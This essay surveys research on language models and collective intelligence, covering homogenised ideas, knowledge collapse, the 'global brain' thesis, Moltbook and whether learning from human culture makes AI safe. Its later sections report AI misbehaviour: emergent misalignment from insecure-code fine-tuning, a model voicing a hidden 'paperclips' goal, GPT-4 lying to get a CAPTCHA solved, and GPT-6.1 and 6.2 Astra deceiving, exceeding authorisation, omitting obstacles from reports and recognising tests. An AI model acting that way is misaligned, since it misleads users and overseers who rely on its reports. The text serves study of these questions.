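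Another experiment found the opposite effect on variety. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues showed more than 800 people earlier ideas for unusual uses of everyday objects, some of them from ChatGPT, and then asked for their own. When many of the examples came from ChatGPT, the group's ideas became more varied, although individual ideas did not become more creative. These participants were simply shown the model's ideas, whereas Doshi and Hauser's writers asked a model for something to build on. A model's suggestions may add variety when people see them alongside other people's ideas, but reduce it when everyone starts from them.

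*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews evidence from outside the laboratory that writing styles are becoming less varied on Reddit and in scientific papers. It also reports that college application essays written by models resemble those of affluent applicants and vary less within each group. Sourati and colleagues worry about a feedback loop in which people adopt a model's common phrases and ways of reasoning and then pass them on to others.

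Much of this evidence is about style, which may matter little to a collective brain. Two scientists can use the same stock phrases to report different discoveries, and plainer English may help a scientist who grew up speaking Thai reach more readers. A narrower range of topics would be more worrying.

Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans (2026) looked for such narrowing in 41.3 million research papers. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, they report that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a nearly 5% smaller range of topics and led to 22% less engagement among scientists. Hao and colleagues think AI draws researchers towards subjects with plenty of data.

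These comparisons cannot fully separate the effect of AI from the kind of scientist who adopts it, since ambitious researchers may publish more and also adopt new tools early. Most of the papers also used older forms of machine learning rather than chatbots. Still, the result fits the stories experiment, because tools that help individuals can also make their work more alike.

### A model of knowledge collapse

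Andrew Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024) studies where this could lead. Knowledge collapse, unlike model collapse, happens to people, and a society can suffer it even if its models never get worse.

Peterson represents everything there is to know about a subject as a bell-shaped distribution, with common views near the centre and rare ones in the tails. His simulation then repeats four steps.

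1. Each person chooses between a full search, which can return anything in the distribution, and a cheaper search with AI, which returns only things near the centre.
2. Whatever people find joins the public stock of knowledge, which consists of recent findings.
3. People benefit when their findings bring public knowledge closer to the true distribution.
4. They use these results to revise their estimates of what each kind of search is worth, and choose again.

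A simplified calculation shows why the tails disappear. Suppose views are normally distributed and the AI returns only those within one standard deviation of the centre. A full search has a 4.6% chance of finding a view more than two standard deviations out. If everyone uses full searches, there is about a 1% chance that the latest 100 findings include no such view. If nine in ten searches use the AI, that chance rises to 63%. People who look only at recent findings would then often see no sign that such views exist.

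The price difference matters because searchers don't receive the full benefit of what they find. Suppose a full search costs 10 and an AI search costs 8. If the full search is worth 1 more to the searcher but 5 more to society as a whole, she will use the AI to save 2, leaving society 3 worse off. In Peterson's default simulation, public beliefs ended up 2.3 times as far from the truth with a 20% discount on AI searches as with no discount.

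The result depends on the assumption that the easier search never returns anything from the tails of the distribution. Models lose rare facts first, but they can search the web, and users can ask for unusual views. GPT-5.4 Pro's proof of Erdős problem 1196 avoided a step that human experts had habitually taken. A model that made rare knowledge easier to find could broaden public knowledge.

In Peterson's model, knowledge collapse would also slow or reverse if the discount shrank or people learned more quickly what rare knowledge is worth. Public funding for archives, fieldwork and unfashionable research would have a similar effect, because it pays people for work that mostly benefits others.

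Nobody has observed this whole process in a real society. Researchers have measured the fall in posts on Stack Overflow, the similarity of stories written with GPT-4's ideas, and the narrower range of AI-assisted science. In Peterson's simulation, such changes combine to move public knowledge away from the truth, but his figure of 2.3 is not an estimate for any real country or subject.

Predictions are also harder because models now influence the culture that researchers use them to study. Guilbeault and colleagues argue, by analogy with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, that as models get better at describing a culture at one moment, forecasts of where it is going become less reliable. Their argument is a reason to distrust long projections from the first few years of chatbot use.

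### Using models to bring people together

Models can also strengthen connections between people. Before chatbots, machine translation on eBay raised exports through the site by 10.9%, according to Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu in *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (2019). This result concerns trade rather than ideas, but it suggests that language barriers had kept many willing buyers and sellers apart. Models can similarly explain one specialist's work to another, which would ease the problem in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' model without requiring everyone to learn the same things.

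Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested a model as a mediator in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. British participants in small groups each wrote an opinion on a political question. The system drafted several statements that might express the group's shared view, predicted how each member would rank them, and used a voting rule to choose one. Members then criticised the chosen statement, and the system revised it.

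Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided after the process. The revised statements also gave weight to minority objections. This is direct evidence that a model can help people agree, at least on the wording of a statement, but it does not show that they judged the issue more accurately. A collective brain also needs some disagreement to remain.

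In *How large language models can reshape collective intelligence* (2024), Jason Burton and colleagues expect models to help more people take part in online collaboration, generate ideas faster and combine information scattered across a group. They also warn that people may stop contributing to shared resources, and that a model may create a false impression of consensus. Their proposals include more open models and outside monitoring of how models affect groups.

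The effect on the human network depends a lot on whether a model's answer is shared with the group. In Tessler and colleagues' experiment, everyone saw the statement and could object to it, while a programmer's chat usually helps only the programmer. KIberblick advises teams to write down solutions that took an agent more than five minutes to find, and to ask questions about open-source software in public forums. This would restore some of what Stack Overflow provided, but it takes effort from people who already have their answer.

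## Do models and their users already form a global brain?

Someone who asks a chatbot for advice and then corrects its answer both takes something from the system and gives something back. The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, argues that two-way connections of this sort make people parts of a global brain, if not today then within several years. Her argument has four premises:

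1. AI keeps improving until at least one system is "hyperintelligent".
2. At least one such system is a global brain, with worldwide reach and close ties to the leading apps and search engines.
3. People connect to that system in a way that both feeds it and changes them.
4. If all this happens, the connected people are part of a global brain.

### Savants and global services

Schneider calls an AI "hyperintelligent" if it is either a superintelligence, which would outdo people at everything, or a "savant", which far outdoes them at some things and does worse at others. Language models are savants. They can write a ten-page paper in seconds, but they also make up facts and tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. She therefore considers the premise about AI's abilities already true. That is hard to dispute, mainly because the premise requires only what current models can do.

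The premise about a global system requires much more. In Schneider's working definition, a global brain is a hyperintelligent artificial system that draws on a large amount of Internet content and has many of the human brain's abilities, such as memory and prediction. It includes "nodes", which can be data centres, sensors or people. Either it pursues its own goals or an organisation controls it, in which case she calls it "leashed in". It must also be a complex adaptive system, meaning that its many parts adjust to one another without a central plan, as in an economy or a flock of birds.

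Her main example is Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google handles about 92% of web searches and also runs email, maps, translation and shared documents. These services exchange data, and Alphabet has commercial reasons to tie them together with increasingly general AI. But Schneider doesn't claim that Alphabet or anyone else has a global brain today. Governments may run secret systems that draw on public ones, and nobody outside can judge how capable or connected these are. She expects the premise to come true within five to ten years, by about 2035 at the latest. That forecast is more useful than the suggestion that a global brain may already exist unnoticed, because failing to find one wouldn't count against that suggestion.

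Schneider's global brain also differs from Heylighen's, which consists of people and their machines. Hers is an artificial system that people connect to. Its nodes can include data centres and sensors, so her definition would still apply if every person disconnected.

### A whole that nobody designed

Schneider is less optimistic than the earlier theorists, partly because of what she and Kyle Kilian call the megasystem control problem. In a megasystem, competing organisations each build and test their own services, and problems arise from how those services interact. The traditional worry about AI, by contrast, is that a single system will outwit its makers.

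Suppose an airline's pricing program raises a fare by 5% whenever searches for a flight jump, and a travel company's agent runs another burst of searches whenever the fare goes up. After ten rounds, a €200 ticket costs about €326, although no more people want to fly than before. Both programs work as intended, and neither company would find the fault by testing its own program.

Schneider thinks services could go beyond such accidents, forming alliances and eventually combining into systems with goals that nobody gave them. Her evidence is an OpenAI experiment in which competing teams of AI players learned to gather objects to gain an advantage in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. The experiment shows that interaction can produce strategies the designers did not plan. But it is weak evidence that rival companies' services would merge into something with its own aims, because OpenAI built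 all the players and rewarded them for winning. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated in a more realistic setting, but they too all belonged to OpenAI.

The more immediate difficulty is knowing where a megasystem begins and ends. One app can pass data to several networks that each use it differently, and some of the participants may be hidden. Schneider calls this the network identification problem. It means developers cannot test a combination they don't know about, and users cannot tell what shapes the answers they get.

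### Using a system and being part of it

Schneider calls people "dynamical nodes" because they send information to a network and also receive information that changes how they behave. A camera that films a beach sends information but receives nothing that changes its behavior. A social media platform, for example, records which posts hold a user's attention and uses this to choose the next ones, which affect what the user looks at. This exchange requires no brain implant, so Schneider considers the premise about people already true.

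Schneider separates this from Andy Clark and David Chalmers's extended mind hypothesis, that a person's mind can include outside objects. Their example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook as other people rely on memory. Critics reply that notebooks and laptops are too loosely connected to the brain to count. Schneider does not settle that dispute, because a person could be part of a global brain even if no part of the global brain belonged to that person's mind.

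The most doubtful step in the argument is from exchanging information with a system to being part of it. For example, a dairy cow might wear a collar that tracks how she moves and eats. Software uses the data to set her feed, which changes how she behaves. She meets Schneider's definition of a dynamical node, but most people would say the software manages her, not that she is part of its intelligence.

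A stricter test would be whether the system solves problems better because of what its participants contribute. One person contributes very little, as does one neuron, so the test makes more sense for groups. If all reporters stopped work, chatbots that search the web would soon be repeating old news, but if everyone stopped asking chatbots for recipes, the recipes they can give would be just as good as before. Reporters, Wikipedia editors and the experts whom developers pay to write tasks therefore have a stronger claim to be parts of the system than most of its users.

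One person's chat about recipes normally has no effect on anyone else's. Schneider could compare such users to people who only buy bread and are still part of the economy, but bread purchases affect the price that other people pay.

A larger system can also harm its parts. Schneider points out that cells in a body have less freedom than cells that live alone, and that people give up some freedom when they form a society. She worries that people who rely on chatbots for advice and companionship will lose some of their ability to act for themselves, especially if companies use what they learn about each user to keep that user engaged.

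### Access to a shared mind

Others have welcomed language models as a way into the noosphere, Teilhard's planetary layer of thought. In their conference talk *Large Language Models*, Gregory Stock and Sadie Stock (2023) call the models portals to it and say the membrane between individual and global mind is thinning rapidly. Peter Russell returns to the subject in *An Intelligent Global Brain*, forty years after his book. He thinks the Internet mostly held data until AI added a new dimension, and he wonders whether people will come to feel that they are all "accessing the same virtual person".

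Access to collective knowledge benefits a language model's users, but it doesn't by itself make them a collective mind. They all use the same weights, yet what one user tells the model does not reach the next. Millions of people can read the same encyclopaedia without thinking together, and a chatbot connects its users hardly more than an encyclopaedia connects its readers.

The journalist Robert Wright makes a more careful case in two essays for his newsletter, Nonzero. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Noosphere*, he calls AI "the crystallization of the noosphere" and suggests that ChatGPT answers a historical question roughly as its sources would if they could vote. (At best, this is true of a model before post-training, which changes the answers it favors.) He also cites the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who describes such AI as a form of social collaboration because it combines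 many people's work.

Wright uses "collaboration" very broadly. Nonzero's *AI and the Noosphere, Part II* counts Isaac Newton's debt to people he never met as well as his letters to Robert Hooke about gravity. Hooke could reply to Newton, unlike the earlier authors Newton relied on. Most of the people who wrote a model's training text are in the same position as those earlier authors, so Lanier's description supports the claim that models originated from these people's work, but not that the models and these people are in a continuing exchange.

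Wright describes AI as only one part of the noosphere, a new kind of node in a network that used to grow mainly by connecting more human minds. This description fits the evidence better than the image of a portal, since models now contribute proofs, programs and web pages that people and other models use.

Heylighen, who uses "global brain" and "noosphere" for the same idea, also gives models a limited role. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) calls them extremely powerful tools with no goals of their own. A thirsty animal searches for water because natural selection has given it a drive to stay alive, but a river that runs dry does nothing to refill itself. In his view, a language model is closer to the river and takes its goals from users' prompts. In the subtitle of a March 2026 post in his newsletter, *The Self-Organizing Universe*, he gives people the job of growing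 information rather than consuming it.

People supply the purposes and models supply knowledge, a division of labour that suits the global brain thesis well. The division is less clear when an agent works for days or takes its prompts from other agents, because the person who started the process may set few of its intermediate goals.

### How far the definition fits

Heylighen describes the global brain as a "self-organizing, adaptive network" of all people and the technologies that connect them. One can check this description against today's chatbots.

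Large language models reach many people, but far from everyone. OpenAI claims 1.2 billion weekly users, or about 15% of the world's roughly eight billion people. Counting other companies' users would raise the share, though many of them probably use ChatGPT too.

Users and models exchange information in every conversation, but most of it stays there. Heylighen and Bollen's learning web adjusted to each visit, whereas a user's correction to a chatbot helps other users only if the company chooses to include it in later training, which may take months.

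The network learns faster than its models do. When someone publishes a model's answer on the web, another model can find it the same day by searching. This is stigmergy, the coordination through traces that Heylighen admires in Wikipedia, and it works without retraining. People also adapt continually, for instance by picking up a model's phrases, and for now they do more of the adapting than the models' weights do.

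Developers' control over their models is what fits the idea of a global brain least. Heylighen did not mind if the software ran on only a few computers, but a self-organising network should not have an owner who can redirect it. When a developer changes how its model handles a political question, every user gets the new answers. Schneider compares the largest technology companies to "soft monopolies", which hold a large market share, discourage competition and make it hard to opt out. An employee who objects to Google still has to use Google Docs if her office edits its documents there.

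Competition between developers limits what any one of them can impose, and anyone with enough hardware can run models whose weights are public. Goertzel has long favoured decentralised development as a more thorough remedy. At present, though, the Internet with its people, sites and models fits Heylighen's description much better than any one company's chatbot and its users.

### The next gain in intelligence

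Evans and colleagues expect this wider network to produce the next large gain in intelligence. They argue that earlier gains came from new forms of social organisation. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language allowed knowledge to accumulate over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy built it into institutions. The Sumerian system of grain accounts worked even though the scribes who kept it did not understand what it did for the economy.

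They think the next such unit will be a mixture of people and AI agents. One person may direct many agents, one agent may serve many people, and the groupings may change several times a day. Eventually, eight billion people would interact with hundreds of billions or trillions of agents.

The historical pattern is real, but the reason for it may not apply to machines. People could not enlarge their brains, so they could become more intelligent only by organising themselves better. Developers can organise models better, but they can also build bigger ones and train them for longer. They may do both, and we cannot tell from the history whether organisation or scale will matter more.

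It is also unclear how much people would contribute. Evans and colleagues write that humans remain in the loop, and they want institutions in which AI systems check one another. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination. A trillion agents would amount to 125 for every person on Earth. If each agent made one important decision a day, people could review only a small fraction of those decisions.

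### Moltbook

Evans and colleagues point to Moltbook as an early glimpse of such a future. It is a forum where AI agents post and people are supposed only to watch. It opened on 28 January 2026, and more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Most of its agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets an agent keep working on someone's computer. The posts included the announcement of a crab-themed religion called Crustafarianism, debates about consciousness and declarations that humanity was obsolete. Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity".

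The forum's agents were much less independent than they looked. The security company Wiz found the forum's database open to anyone and learned from it that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the claimed 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents per account. Reporters at 404 Media found that a person could post as any agent.

Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure how much of the activity was autonomous. An OpenClaw agent left alone wakes at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, and decides whether to post. A person can tell it to post at any time. Li therefore calculated, for each agent,

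CoV = (standard deviation of the gaps between posts) / (average gap)

An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.18. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores 1.3. Li classified agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1 as human-influenced.

Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, and the timing of their comments suggested coordinated bots.

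When the site returned after a 44-hour shutdown, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. That is well above their share of the whole sample, so irregular agents tended to have attentive owners. This doesn't prove that the owners dictated the posts, and regular timing is only weak evidence that an agent acted alone, since a person can schedule spam. Outages can also distort the score. An agent that posts ten times at four-hour intervals and then misses two days scores about 1.6, so the 15.3% may be too low if such gaps remain in the data.

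An agent's owner partly shapes what it posts, even when nobody prompts it. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files in which owners set an agent's beliefs, personality and rules for posting, and compares the result to a programmable persona. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), by contrast, describes the site Moltbook as a society with no human users in the loop. Moltbook was designed to work that way but could not enforce it. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) notes that checks on whether an agent or a person ran an account were weak or absent.

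Human influence discredited Moltbook as a machine society, but it also makes Moltbook a better match for Heylighen's definition, because the network included both people and machines. It was still a poor brain, because its agents were well connected but had little back-and-forth discussion. According to Li, 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and agents returned one another's comments 23 times less often than people do on social networks. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports short paths between agents, as in human networks, but suggests that the activity may be a thin imitation of human forums.

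According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*, the site also ended up with a large owner, Meta, which confirmed the purchase on 10 March 2026. By then, Moltbook claimed about 2.8 million agents.

### General intelligence from many linked agents

A network with a better division of labour might do what Moltbook did not. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork AGI", a group of agents none of which is an AGI by itself. Such a group might write a financial report by having one agent find company filings, another extract the figures, a third analyse the trend, and a fourth assign the work and combine the results.

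Part of their case is economic. Suppose the best model costs $5 per task, and specialised models can do nine tasks in ten for 50 cents each. Sending each task to the cheapest capable model cuts the average cost to 95 cents. Shared protocols that let agents find and instruct one another make this easier. A patchwork could emerge gradually, or quite suddenly if someone introduced a much better program for assigning tasks.

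Their other premise was that no single model came close to having all the necessary skills. That gap has narrowed since December 2025, when they put most models' time horizon on software tasks below three hours. The economic argument still holds, because even a model that can do everything may be too expensive for most jobs.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that a network counts as a patchwork AGI if it routinely solves tasks, across a wide range of fields, that none of its members can solve alone. This is a better test of collective intelligence than the number of agents or messages. There is no evidence that Moltbook passes it. The forecasting systems that combine several companies' models may pass a version of the test limited to one field.

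People could play very different roles in such a network. Tomašev and colleagues mostly describe an economy of agents in which people direct the work and check the results. That would fit the global brain thesis, though with far more machines than Heylighen had in mind. Tomašev and colleagues also consider a network that sets its own objectives and hires people only for narrow jobs, such as manual work. Schneider gives a small example of the second arrangement, in which GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have poor eyesight. The person was a working part of the system without knowing what it was.

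A network of this second kind would still connect people and machines through the Internet, so it could fit the wording of Heylighen's definition. But it would no longer serve goals chosen by its users, which in the thesis is what made people more than components.

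## Does learning from human culture, or depending on people, make a model safe?

In 2012 Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt proposed nine ways to make artificial general intelligence more likely to turn out well for people, including linking it tightly to the global brain. They believed self-improving machines would eventually outgrow the human network, but they thought the early stages might go better if a machine developed in contact with a wide range of people and with the information on the Internet.

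Goertzel and Pitt expected this contact to shape the machine's values. Many people could train it at once, for example by reacting to characters it controlled in online games, and reactions from well-liked players could count for more. Developers could also use wikis, social media and surveys to find out what people collectively want, and build that into the machine's highest goals. They also thought a machine should not rewrite itself in isolation. Consulting people and other machines might slow its progress, but would make it less likely to change in ways nobody wanted.

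They saw that shared values are hard to find on the Internet, since people there mostly talk to those who agree with them, often in very short messages. So they wanted people with opposing views to work through possible futures together in detail, and hoped to base the machine's goals on a blend of their perspectives rather than an average. They also conceded that a machine will consult people about its own redesign only if it already has a strong motive to do so. This is a serious limitation, because contact with people is supposed to give the machine good motives.

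Today's chatbots resemble this plan in some ways. They learned from the Internet, a large share of humanity talks to them, and people rate their answers. There are two separate reasons to hope this makes them safe. The first is inheritance, since a model that absorbs human knowledge may absorb human values with it. The second is dependence, since a system that needs people has a reason to preserve them, and people can withhold what it needs.

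### Characters learned from text

A model cannot predict stories, arguments or advice well without some representation of what people want and what they consider right. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5 before post-training. The model continued a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. In the continuation, David has to choose between helping a friend and protecting his own ambitions, and he gives her a lukewarm reference.

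Marks and colleagues argue that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many such characters, or personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, developers don't have to define honesty mathematically. They can draw on the concept of honesty that the model has already learned from the many passages in which people practise it, praise it or complain that it is missing. AlphaGo Zero had no such concept because it learned only from Go.

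Some evidence supports this account. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology", as a human author would. Researchers have also found patterns of activity inside the model that appear when people in the training text flatter someone. Strengthening these patterns makes the Assistant flatter its user, so the model seems to use the same concepts for the Assistant as for human characters.

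But a model can represent honesty without being honest. It has to represent the murderer as well as the detective to predict a crime novel. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a private thought about hiding its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from accounts of AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded this goal and think the model took it from familiar depictions of AI.

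Even a model that reliably acted on human values could be dangerous. Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, points out that most people who have caused mass destruction were not psychopaths and shared broadly human values. He distinguishes "warm" alignment, where a system shares people's goals, from "cold" alignment, where it never does anything horrible to them, whatever its goals are. Avoiding catastrophe requires only cold alignment, but learning from human culture is mainly a reason to expect warm alignment.

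Marks and colleagues also leave open whether the Assistant is the only agent involved. The model might have aims of its own and play the Assistant only when that serves them, or it might resemble a simulation program that has no aims and only computes what the Assistant would do. If the model does have its own aims, a kind and honest Assistant would be weak evidence that the model is safe.

### Training on insecure code

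Jan Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that narrow training can easily change a model's general behaviour. They took models already trained to be helpful and harmless and fine-tuned them on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The models then started praising dictators and recommending crimes in answers unrelated to code, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). They gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% of the time on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that this effect, called emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

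The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. Learning to write bad code was therefore not enough to make the models misaligned, and they seemed to be affected more by what the code implied about its author.

Marks and colleagues explain this as an inference about character. Suppose a model starts by treating the Assistant as 98% likely to be careful and 2% likely to be malicious. A careful assistant leaves a security flaw in one answer in 100, and a malicious one does so in half of its answers. By Bayes' rule, a single flawed answer raises the probability of malice to

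(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.51

and a second raises it to about 0.98. If the user had asked for flawed code, however, both characters would supply it equally often, and the probability would stay at 2%.

Training does not literally perform this calculation, but the comparison suggests a remedy that works, called inoculation prompting. If developers reword the training prompts so that the user explicitly asks for insecure code, models trained on the same code no longer become broadly misaligned.

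Nadaf looked for such a character inside a model with 14 billion weights before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious, and Nadaf recorded how its internal activity differed. The differences were similar across four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf removed this shared pattern throughout a narrow fine-tuning run, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding the pattern to the original model, without any fine-tuning, led to misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

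This is strong evidence that the pattern matters in that model, but removing it is not yet a practical cure, because doing so also stopped the model from learning the behaviour it was being fine-tuned for. Nadaf's runs on code did not reproduce the contrast Betley and colleagues found between insecure code and the educational version. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the educational version.

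In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) doubt that fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful datasets makes it switch to an evil character. They fine-tuned six models on such datasets and tested them on 822 real user requests that a model could answer harmfully. The more a request differed from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation, the less harmful the answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73. This trend did not appear when they instead instructed a model to play an evil character. They averaged scores over groups of up to 20 requests, so individual answers would be harder to predict.

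The format of the training data also had a large effect on misalignment. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, misalignment fell by about half on average across their tests. They also found almost no similarity between the internal changes that insecure code and bad medical advice caused in one model, whereas Nadaf found that code shared a pattern with the other subjects. This disagreement may be partly because Nadaf measured a model before fine-tuning, while Li and colleagues measured models after it.

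If Li and colleagues are right, the damage from bad training spreads less widely than the first reports suggested, and developers can partly predict where it will appear. That makes accidental damage less worrying. But the benefits of good training might be just as limited, in which case a model that behaves well on familiar questions could still behave badly on unfamiliar ones.

Asking a model about its values is not a reliable way to check whether it is safe. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, but others that behaved harmfully identified as aligned AI systems.

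### What people write about AI

Human culture also includes a lot of writing about AI, some of it about machines that deceive or kill people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this writing influences how a model behaves. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, varying only the text about AI. One learned from ordinary web text. For another, they removed about 9% of the text by filtering out most discussion of AI, along with unfavourable portrayals of other non-human minds. Two more learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems acted badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

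Each test question offered an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model must design its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. Tice and colleagues drew some questions from articles and others from textbooks, and wrote synthetic documents only for the situations in the article questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

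| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The last row is the best experimental result for the optimists. The good examples helped even in situations the synthetic documents did not cover, and they still helped after post-training. With identical post-training and an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. In one comparison, adding the documents only in the last 1% of training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout.

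The other rows give less support to the idea of inheritance. The model trained on unfiltered human writing did worse than the one trained on little text about AI, and the largest improvement came from documents that researchers had other models write for the purpose. The choice of training text therefore seems to matter more than the amount of human writing in it. Random answers would score 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% may reflect a weak grasp of the questions as much as a bad disposition.

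The models were small, and the test asked them to choose between two written options, which is much simpler than acting as an agent. Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the training runs. Training on the good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment, so narrow fine-tuning could still undo some of the benefit.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Tice and colleagues left out reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which developers now rely on to train capable agents. Good habits from pre-training may not survive it. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, did not always accurately report what it had done, and tended to go beyond what users had authorised without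 checking with them.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better at finishing tasks instead of stopping early, but sometimes turned to outside tools even when doing so could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described how hard it is to balance persistence against staying within limits. Developers want an agent to look for another way when a program crashes, but not when it lacks permission to open a file. A training process that mainly rewards finished tasks may teach the agent to work around both.

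That is only a possible explanation, because OpenAI had not yet investigated the cause when it announced the decision. But a model trained on a vast amount of human writing can clearly become less trustworthy from one version to the next. People also have some of the same faults, such as often exaggerating what they have done.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment measures in OpenAI's tests, but more often left out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes its good scores harder to trust.

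OpenAI noticed the problem and held GPT-6.1 Astra back, so an optimist can reply that people were still in control. But a single company made that decision, and the people who wrote the training text had no say in it.

### What dependence is worth

The people who wrote a model's training text cannot withdraw it. The model's past dependence on them could therefore protect them only if it had some sense of obligation to them, which would depend on its values rather than its needs.

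AI systems still depend on people to make their chips and run their power stations, so a system that killed everyone tomorrow would soon stop running. A system that plans ahead and has any long-term goal would therefore avoid killing everyone for as long as it depends on people.

Dependence does protect people, but only those the system needs, and only as far as it needs them. Plantation owners depended on the people they enslaved, which gave them a reason to keep those people working but not to free them. If a system needed only 100,000 engineers and technicians, that need would give it no reason to look after the other eight billion people.

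Dependence also weakens as substitutes become cheaper. Suppose a technician's work is worth €300 a day to the owner of a data centre, and nobody else can do it. The owner would pay up to €300 rather than lose her. If a robot can do the same job for €100 a day, she can't demand more than €100. Once the robot costs €10, she has almost no bargaining power, even though her work is as useful as before and nobody has set out to harm her.

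Withholding help can even speed up the process, because a strike makes the robot a better investment. Models depend on people to report events, but a strike by reporters would likewise encourage developers to install more sensors and send agents to read public records. People have the most influence where substitutes for them are poor and they can act together before anyone builds better ones.

### Institutions that no longer need people

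*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies this reasoning to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. The second influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Even regimes that treated people terribly needed them. This dependence left people some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet their basic needs.

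AI could remove this influence without any machine seizing power. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to workers and consumer spending makes up around 70%, so people direct most of what the economy produces by spending their wages. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms that keep employing people lose customers to firms that don't. Wages then stop being people's main source of money and of influence over what firms produce. A state that gets most of its taxes from AI companies also has less reason to listen to its citizens.

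Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people's spending directs 70 of them. After tenfold growth, it produces 1,000 and people's spending directs 140. People are twice as rich, but their share of decisions about production has dropped from 70% to 14%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can no longer afford necessities.

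This argument applies even if models behave well. An honest, obedient assistant can replace an accountant just as well as a deceptive one, and probably better. Kulveit and colleagues therefore conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. Even if models inherited excellent values from human writing, their owners could use them in ways that leave most people with little influence.

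Institutions do not necessarily abandon people they don't need. Pensioners keep their incomes and votes after they stop working, because laws, families and their own political power protect them. Some monarchies support their citizens generously with oil revenue but give them little say in government. These examples suggest that people could live comfortably without being economically necessary, but their comfort would depend on rules that others could change.

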